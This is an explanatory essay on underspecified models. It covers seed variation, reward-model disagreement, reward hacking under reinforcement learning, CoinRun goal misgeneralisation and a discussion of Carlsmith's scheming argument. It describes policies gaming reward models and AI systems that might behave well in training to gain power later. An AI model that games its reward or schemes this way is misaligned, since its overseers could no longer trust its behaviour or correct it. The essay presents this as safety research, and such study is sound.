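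One of their examples is almost a textbook flat maximum. A polygenic risk score adds up a person's genetic variants, each multiplied by a weight. Many variants occur together so regularly that analysts keep only one from each cluster to represent the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predict pressure inside the eye, choosing different representatives each time. The scores did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the British test group and in the non-British group was only 0.135. The choice of representative hardly matters while the variants in a cluster occur together, just as opposite weightings of three attributes nearly agreed when the attributes correlated at 0.9.

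Neural networks share the basic pattern, but they build their own features from pixels or words instead of using a fixed list of attributes, and two copies may build different features. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the example of photographs that show birds in nature and cars in cities. A classifier can rely on the object's shape or on the background. Both methods fit the labels on these photographs, but they give different answers for a bird in a street. Teney and colleagues trained several models to differ from one another and obtained three that gave the same answers to most questions about a collection of pictures while relying on different parts of the pictures.

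The mathematics of weighted sums helps little here because it compares weights on a shared list of attributes. Comparing the parameters of two networks is much less informative, since renumbering a network's internal units reorders its parameters without changing its outputs. Close agreement on ordinary photographs also doesn't limit the errors a classifier can make on other photographs. For example, a classifier that relies on the background may misclassify every bird photographed in a street.

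For one simplified type of network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one copy of the network, can triple its error while hardly affecting another copy that is equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Testing with a single shift therefore won't reveal every copy's weakness. When they tested whether language models could tell if one sentence follows from another, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a good result on one was little evidence about the others.

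Statisticians had already described part of this problem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces it to Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect" of 2001, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is below some threshold. Waller's fungible weights are a simple example. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same case. Teney and colleagues distinguish predictive multiplicity from underspecification because it can arise on ordinary data, as when two equally valid weightings lead to different students being admitted.

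### How much of the spread is real

Two networks can get different test scores by luck, even if they would be equally accurate over an unlimited supply of images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured how much of the difference luck explains. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.149 points in test accuracy. If each network's errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points. The excess variance implied that the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. The network that did best on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half.

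He then applied the same correction to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The true spread was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object, more than seven times as much. Jordan's results confirmed both parts of the earlier finding. The copies were almost equally good on familiar images and really did differ on unfamiliar ones. But the differences on sketches were modest, and the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be a little over one point apart.

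The main contrary evidence comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as using a tumour detector at a new hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found large drops in performance but little extra spread between runs. They report an average standard deviation of 2.6% on the changed data and 2.0% on familiar data. Their figures for individual datasets give an even smaller gap, about 2.2 against 2.1. On the tumour data, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, while the spread rose only from 5.2 to 6.4 points.

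These averages leave out two datasets. In one, a set of toxic comments, the spread was 0.1 points over all comments but 3.6 points for the worst-scoring demographic group. Koh and colleagues excluded it because scores on small groups naturally vary more. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion also removes the kind of difference that a stratified evaluation is meant to detect. Some of the spreads are imprecise because they come from as few as three runs.

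Even so, the result limits how far one can generalise from pixelated photographs, because in most of the WILDS datasets the copies got worse together. Koh and colleagues suggest that their set-up may have reduced the differences, since the training data came from several hospitals, cameras or regions, and they chose among models using data from yet another. Varied training data can rule out models that would fit the data from a single hospital. ObjectNet, which also uses real photographs instead of artificial corruptions, had likewise produced little extra spread in accuracy.

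### Larger models and fewer seeds

The protocol has become much harder to apply since 2020 because pretraining a large language model is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters and estimated that training the family with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so that each had ten seeds. They mention one study that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, but the intermediate versions of those models are not public. Evidence from comparing seeds therefore comes mostly from models far smaller than the leading ones.

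In the experiments by van der Wal and colleagues, accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two runs where training had become unstable. Individual answers were less consistent, and agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular options, this means that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Predictive multiplicity can therefore persist when accuracy scores look stable.

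Larger models seem to converge more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same model family and compared the next-word probabilities of copies trained with different seeds. The copies diverged early in training, as they began to use context, and then the larger ones slowly became more alike. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Copies agreed well on common words, but on rare words they ended further apart than they had been before training.

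Whether a larger model learns a skill may still depend on the random seed if the training data contains few examples of that skill. Instead of pretraining models from scratch, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomly reset the last layers of existing Qwen models 80 times and then continued training them. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the new data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored near zero. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format, but they split into the same two groups when the data included fewer such questions. Differences between seeds may therefore be greatest for skills that a model has only just enough capacity or data to learn.

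Most developers now start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so they can vary only the fine-tuning seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each set-up. Harmfulness always rose above the original model's level, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most variable case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82.

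The pretraining seed may matter more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on facts about the distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, without giving them the coordinates. They fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The stress test mixed the two groups.

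The models' final pretraining losses, a measure of prediction error, were within 5% of one another, and the median model answered 89% of familiar fine-tuning questions correctly. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models scored above 30%, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference. A team that builds a classifier or reward model from one shared model would miss this source of variation if it changed only the fine-tuning seed.

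Yang and Park traced the differences to how the models represented the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates had no effect. They also trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activations, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs did not help, even though the outputs then matched more closely. A similar transfer worked in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, so the effect also occurs outside the artificial task. No one has shown how large it is in a leading model.

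Limiting how quickly fine-tuning could change the internal representations made ordinary evaluation more informative. Without the limit, fine-tuning changed many poor models' representations enough for them to answer the familiar questions. Accuracy on those questions ranged from 10% to 86% once the limit was applied, and its correlation with accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

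Behaviour outside the training domain can also be fairly predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, then measured how often they did so on others. They converted the rates to a probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching point on a normal curve. On this scale, the rate on the training topic explained at least 90% of the variation in the rate on the other topic for 14 pairs of topics. When they predicted the rates of a model left out of the fit, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers.

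The runs differed in settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, so they do not isolate the effect of the seed. The relation also changed with which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. For models trained on unsafe medical advice, the line predicting unsafe home-repair advice had a slope of 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Two models that give unsafe medical advice equally often can therefore differ in how often they give unsafe repair advice.

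## Reward models that agree until something optimises against them

Developers use a reward model's scores to select outputs or to train the language model that produces them, so the scores affect which outputs the reward model scores next. An image classifier's labels don't change the photographs in its test set in this way. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, that kind becomes more common. Two reward models with the same accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore lead to quite different language models.

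### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from pairs. People read a prompt and two responses to it, then choose the response they prefer. The standard statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁)]).

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. A lead of one point gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then check its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher score. People often disagree, so even an excellent reward model can fall well short of 100%.

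Developers commonly use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model, called the policy, to write higher-scoring responses. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score during this training, equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it began. Best-of-*n* moves the distribution by at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 3.2 for 64. Reinforcement learning usually moves it much further.

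Both methods change the responses but not the prompts, and changes to the responses harm a reward model more. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model for English summaries on translated text. It ranked 72.3% of the English pairs correctly. Translating only the prompts into French, Spanish or German lowered this to 70.3% on average, while translating only the responses lowered it to 65.7%.

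### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) retrained reward models with new random seeds. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helping a user in conversation, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

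At the largest size, the reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% in the conversation task (standard deviation 0.6 points). With differences this small, an engineer would have had little reason to prefer one model to another.

But they often made different choices. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same Reddit summary from *n* candidates. For the last two columns, one model picked a summary and both models scored how much better it was than a random one. The columns give the improvement by the other model's scores as a share of the improvement by the scores of the model that picked it.

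| Candidates | Same pick by chance | Same pick, different pretraining seeds | Same pick, shared pretraining seed | Improvement confirmed, different seeds | Improvement confirmed, shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 86% | 76% | 90% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% | 57% | 76% | 89% |
| 64 | 2% | 26% | 43% | 76% | 89% |

With 16 candidates, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time at every size, in both the Reddit and the conversation task, but many of these disagreements were between summaries with similar scores. With 64 candidates, two models picked different summaries about three-quarters of the time, yet by each model's scores, the other's pick still achieved 76% of the improvement. This figure stayed steady, which fits the earlier rule that an admissions committee's share of the attainable advantage doesn't depend on the number of applicants.

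All 25 reward models learned from the same comparisons, so the closer agreement between models with a shared pretraining seed must come from pretraining. That seed determined, among other things, which sample of web text the model was pretrained on. A reward model therefore inherits part of its weighting from the language model it was built on, even if the preference data don't constrain that part. Bai and colleagues had earlier compared two reward models trained on separate halves of a preference dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues argued that this comparison may have understated the problem because both models had the same pretraining.

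Larger reward models did not remove the disagreement. For reward models with different pretraining seeds, the confirmed share with 64 candidates was 80% at the smallest size, 74% at the middle size and 76% at the largest. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of its summaries diverged as training continued. They diverged most when the reward models had different pretraining and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was small.

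### What ensembles repaired

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and tried several ways to combine the scores, including the average, the median and the average minus the standard deviation. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all comparisons unchanged, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give scores ten points apart. The median or minimum of such scores would mean nothing, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulled the scores of the two responses in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

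A separate, larger T5 reward model scored the results. With 64 candidates, a single reward model's pick beat a summary from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90.0%. In reinforcement learning, long training against a single reward model often made scores from the larger model fall while the training reward kept rising, which researchers call reward hacking. With ensembles that varied the pretraining seed, this happened only when the members were of the smallest size.

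The ensemble members also shared errors. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the ones they preferred were much shorter than the policy's. In the news task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that asserts little is unlikely to contradict its source.

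Averaging an ensemble of reward models cannot correct an error they all make. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models disagree usefully about cases near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. They also found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the reward models' preference data, than when it was the larger T5 model, which had learned from those data.

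### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Suppose a language model's responses to a prompt have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for 1% that are padded lists with a value of 0. A reward model scores every other response correctly but gives each list a 2. It orders 98% of random pairs correctly, and its average error is only 0.02 points. The table shows what happens when the reward model's highest-scoring response is chosen from *n* responses.

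| Candidates | Chance of picking a list | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick | True value with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Selection helps at first, because most sets of four or 16 candidates contain no list. A set of 256 nearly always contains one, and the selected response is then much worse than a random one, although the score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

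Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For best-of-*n*, a low enough error does guarantee it, because choosing from *n* candidates can make any particular response at most *n* times as likely as before. The average error on the selected responses is therefore at most *n* times the average error on ordinary ones. In the example, this limit is 0.32 with 16 candidates, and the actual error is 0.30. The regret is at most twice the limit, because the reward model may underrate the best candidate as well as overrate the one it picks.

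For any fixed number of candidates *n*, a small enough average error guarantees a small regret. But if *n* can grow without limit, no average error above zero guarantees this, because all the error may be in a few responses that selection will eventually pick.

Other errors do much less damage. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) considers a reward model whose scores equal the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The paper solves for the relation between accuracy and overoptimisation numerically, but the earlier formula for the share of pairs that two weightings order differently gives it exactly. If θ is the angle between the true and the learned reward, accuracy is 1 − θ/π, and best-of-*n* achieves a fraction cos θ of the attainable gain at any *n*. Each point of apparent gain corresponds to cos²θ points of true gain.

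At 75% accuracy, θ is 45°, so selection keeps 71% of the attainable gain, and half of the apparent gain is real. With 256 candidates, this reward model would be far more useful than the one that was right about 98% of pairs but overrated lists. The steady 76% among the T5 reward models resembles the case of independent noise, while the spread of lists under reinforcement learning resembles the case of the model that overrated them.

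### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers would like a benchmark to predict how a reward model will perform before they train a policy on it. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the attainable gain the substitute delivered.

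The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. Choosing from more candidates hardly ever lowered the true score when the true reward was the model trained on unaltered labels, but with nearly all the substitutes it eventually did when the true reward was a model trained with 15% of its labels reversed.

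The choice of test pairs affected the correlation. The most informative pairs compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-*n*, and very good responses with middling ones for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning optimising more strongly, which moves the policy to where the reward model has to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.68 for best-of-*n* and from 0.64 to 0.69 for reinforcement learning.

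A reward model can also rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their spread. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write score between 0.50 and 0.51, training will change the policy slowly, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum time by ten.

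One experiment tested the idea on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked all responses in the true order but squeezed their scores together, giving a variance of 0.11. Another, trained on the policy's own responses, had a variance of 0.63 but ordered only 66% of such responses correctly. The true reward rose significantly more slowly under the perfectly accurate model. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models did better than direct training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall.

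After one pass, improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation comes partly from including the artificially squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not usually do harm. An average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, at 0.94. Higher variance helps the policy change quickly, and higher accuracy makes those changes more likely to raise the true reward.

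Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models did in best-of-*n* selection, but that in reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. A single ranking of reward models is therefore better evidence about selection than about training.

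### Attributes that rise together

Some of the shared errors probably start in the preference data. If complete answers tend to be long, people who choose complete answers will also tend to choose long ones, and a reward model can fit their choices by rewarding either quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, studied a case where they knew the right weights. They took responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and labelled pairs using a reward of 1/4 times the truthfulness rating plus 3/4 times the instruction-following rating. The reward models were given only the texts and the labels.

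Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly the two attributes were correlated. They tested each reward model on new pairs from the same source and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column gives the share of pairs that their formula, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, predicts will conflict in this way if ratings are normally distributed.

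| Correlation in training | Pairs in conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, while accuracy on conflicts fell by almost 7 points. The reward model did worse on conflicts even when they made up half the training pairs, probably because conflicts are often close calls, so not all of the gap between the last two columns is due to the correlation. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63, so the third row is close to the realistic case.

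As in graduate admissions, two positive weightings can disagree only on pairs where the attributes conflict. At a correlation of 0.9, a reward model that gave the two attributes equal weight would get about a quarter of those pairs wrong, but only about 4% of ordinary pairs. An engineer who measured accuracy on ordinary pairs might not notice the problem.

What labellers value can also be correlated with the prompts they write. In a dataset from Anthropic, one group of labellers judged helpfulness and mostly asked for assistance, while another judged harmlessness and tried to provoke harmful answers. A reward model trained on this data can confuse what a labeller values with what she asked about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset with added synthetic labels to examine how a labeller interested in helpfulness would judge answers to provocative prompts, and how one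 interested in harmlessness would judge answers to requests for assistance.

When prompt and goal always matched in training, a simple reward model was right 64.1% of the time on matching cases and 54.9% on mismatched ones, where chance is 50%. A model with separate outputs for the two goals, trained to discard information about the type of prompt, scored 68.4% and 53.5%. It beat the simple model on mismatched cases only when the training data included some mismatches. With one mismatch in five, it scored 61.3% on mismatched cases, compared with 56.7% for the simple model.

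### What comparisons leave out

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when a single reward model combines the choices of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If everyone cares equally, A is better on average. But if each person in the majority gains one unit from A and each person in the minority gains three from B, then B is better by 0.6 units per person. Both populations produce the same comparisons, so training a reward model on comparisons of this kind cannot reveal which answer would do more good, however many are collected.

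With one comparison per person, the data also look the same whether a population is indifferent between two answers or evenly and bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, under certain assumptions about their preferences. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

A reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one everyone prefers. If it could score each response independently, standard training on complete data would always preserve a unanimous preference. But real reward models score all responses with the same parameters, and Ge and colleagues proved that this can break the guarantee for models that are weighted sums of fixed features. A weighting that fits most comparisons well may reverse one on which everyone agrees, because correcting it would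 worsen the fit to other comparisons.

Some developers try to represent disagreement by giving each response a spread as well as an average score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved that comparisons do not determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. For example, a lead of 1 with spreads of 1 and a lead of 2 with spreads of 2 both imply that 76% of people will prefer the first response. This ambiguity doesn't affect which response is best, but it matters when a system has to decide whether the best response is good enough to send.

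Fang and colleagues resolve it with two rough labels per response, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. If 84% of judgments place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its average quality and spread must both be 1. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so any bias in those models could enter the new reward model.

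### Limits on how far the policy moves

Developers can get good results from a flawed reward model if they don't optimise too hard. If training penalises moving away from the old policy with weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(*r*/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Halpern and colleagues point out that when λ is small, a slight difference in reward can shift a lot of probability. In the example with the padded lists, only 4% of responses are lists at λ = 1, and the average true value rises from 0.50 to 0.56. At λ = 0.2, 88% of responses are lists and the average true value falls to 0.09.

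Eisenstein and colleagues' conversation experiments show the same pattern. The table gives the larger T5 model's average score for policies trained with different penalties. Zero has no special meaning on this scale.

| Penalty λ | One small reward model (220 million parameters) | Average of five small ones, different pretraining | One large reward model (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 |
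| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

At a penalty of 0.1, the single small reward model was nearly as useful as the large one, but at 0.025 it was 2.67 points behind. The ensemble made a large difference under weak penalties and very little under strong ones, because strong penalties left less room to exploit a reward model's errors. Strong penalties also led to a worse policy than the large reward model could have supported with a much weaker penalty.

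The right penalty depends on how good the reward model is, so choosing it requires a separate judge, which may share the reward model's errors. At a penalty of 0.05, an ensemble of medium-sized reward models produced the policy that answered with lists about half the time. The larger T5 model gave policies trained with this ensemble an average score of 2.10 at that penalty and 1.50 at a penalty of 0.1. A developer who relied on those scores would have chosen the weaker penalty and ended up with the policy that overused lists.

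Another option is to keep the weights out of training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that training a model on one fixed weighting makes it less useful when people's objectives differ or change, and can amplify errors in the reward. His main example is a yes-or-no prediction. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic should treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. If that ratio changes, the clinic can change the threshold without retraining the model, provided training has kept its probabilities accurate.

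His proof assumes that building preferences into training makes additional information less valuable, but he shows that some common ways of weighting errors don't have this effect. It also assumes that users can work out the right decision from the probabilities. If that takes too much effort, he finds that building the preferences in can be better.

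## A game agent whose two goals coincided in training

Some comparisons in the preference data for reward models set truthfulness against instruction-following, but in the video game CoinRun, two goals coincided on every training level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent, and the coin is the only source of reward.

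In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The designers had specified the reward correctly, since the agent earned it only for the coin.

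An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the success rate should be compared with a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek the coin out, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. Random placement in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000) cut the failures by about two thirds, and larger shares reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that letting the coin lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% of every training level also taught the agent to find coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues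 trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that always lay somewhere in the upper right corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### What the agent had learned instead

"Run to the end" could itself mean moving right or reaching the wall, because the training levels end at a wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. This suggests it had learned to move right, since an agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have stopped.

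The agent's network had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The network had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, one for choosing actions and another for estimating future reward.

To distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path through a grid. The first is that an agent is heading for some square, with every square equally likely in advance. The second is that a simple device chooses each move by a fixed rule based on what it is facing. For a path they constructed to lead efficiently to the wrong square, the probability that an agent had produced it was above 99.9%. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the probability was about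 7%. The calculation is feasible in a small grid but quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### A maximum that is completely flat

Suppose we describe an agent's goal as a weight *w* on getting the coin and 1 − *w* on reaching the end of the level. In training, the coin is at the end, so an agent that finishes a level achieves both. When the coin is elsewhere, taking it ends the level, so the agent has to choose between them.

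| Weight on the coin | Weight on the end | Score for finishing a training level | Score for taking a moved coin | Score for running to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Every weighting gives the same score in training. In the earlier formula for the correlation between two composites, setting *r* = 1 makes the numerator and the denominator both equal (*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*b*₁ + *b*₂), so ρ is 1 for any weights with a positive sum. Training doesn't determine even the sign of the coin weight, since the agent in the last row dislikes coins and would still have a perfect training record. A million more levels from the same generator would leave all five rows tied, because the weightings are exactly equivalent on the levels it produces.

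Moving the coin in a few levels makes the rewards for the two goals differ slightly. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into half of the moved ones, it loses 1% of the attainable reward when the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels. In CoinRun, this small difference was enough to change the result of most of the training.

The two goals do not have to coincide perfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening the chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

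### Counting goals and weighing them

When goals tie in training, training does not necessarily choose among them at random. One argument for expecting an unintended goal is nevertheless based on counting. Many goals would produce good behaviour in training and only a few are what the designers want, so a trained system probably has one of the others. Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. In this version, a wide variety of goals could motivate such scheming, which seems to make it likely.

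Learning procedures have an inductive bias, meaning they favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. In a common model of this bias, each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability, so simpler goals are more likely. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits, a thousand rivals take 50 bits each, and one more rival takes 25. If all these goals were equally likely, the intended goal would have about one chance in a thousand. Under the simplicity bias, it has a probability of about 3%, the 25-bit rival has about 97%, and the thousand 50-bit rivals have about 0.003% combined.

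The number of rivals may still matter indirectly. *Scheming AIs* sets out an argument that many goals can motivate scheming, so training has a wide range in which to find a simple one. Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of this set with the simplicity of a particular goal in it. For example, "any goal that favours gaining power" is a short description, but many of the goals it covers would each need a long one.

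The CoinRun result suggests that training was consistently biased towards the wrong goal, rather than picking a goal at random. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds, whereas the image classifiers described earlier differed from seed to seed on unfamiliar pictures. If each run had been equally likely to produce an agent that seeks the coin or one that moves right, five runs would all have agreed only one time in 16. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it relies on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Moving right is also useful almost everywhere in a level, while the coin matters only at the end.

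A consistent bias is useful to designers only if they know what it favours, and what it favours can change between similar experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026) ran newer maze experiments, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, in which shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, so the type of network alone doesn't explain the difference.

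### When a simpler goal beats a better one

Simplicity may do more than break ties. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the structure of the training data influences which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. For an idealised Bayesian learner with *n* examples, the probability of ending up near a particular solution is roughly proportional to e^−*F*, where

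*F* = *nℓ* + λ ln *n*.

Here *ℓ* is the solution's average error on the examples, and λ measures its complexity. λ is lower when the network's parameters can vary more freely around the solution with little loss of accuracy. If the simpler of two solutions has a larger error by Δ*ℓ* and a lower complexity by Δλ, the learner prefers it as long as

*n* / ln *n* < Δλ / Δ*ℓ*.

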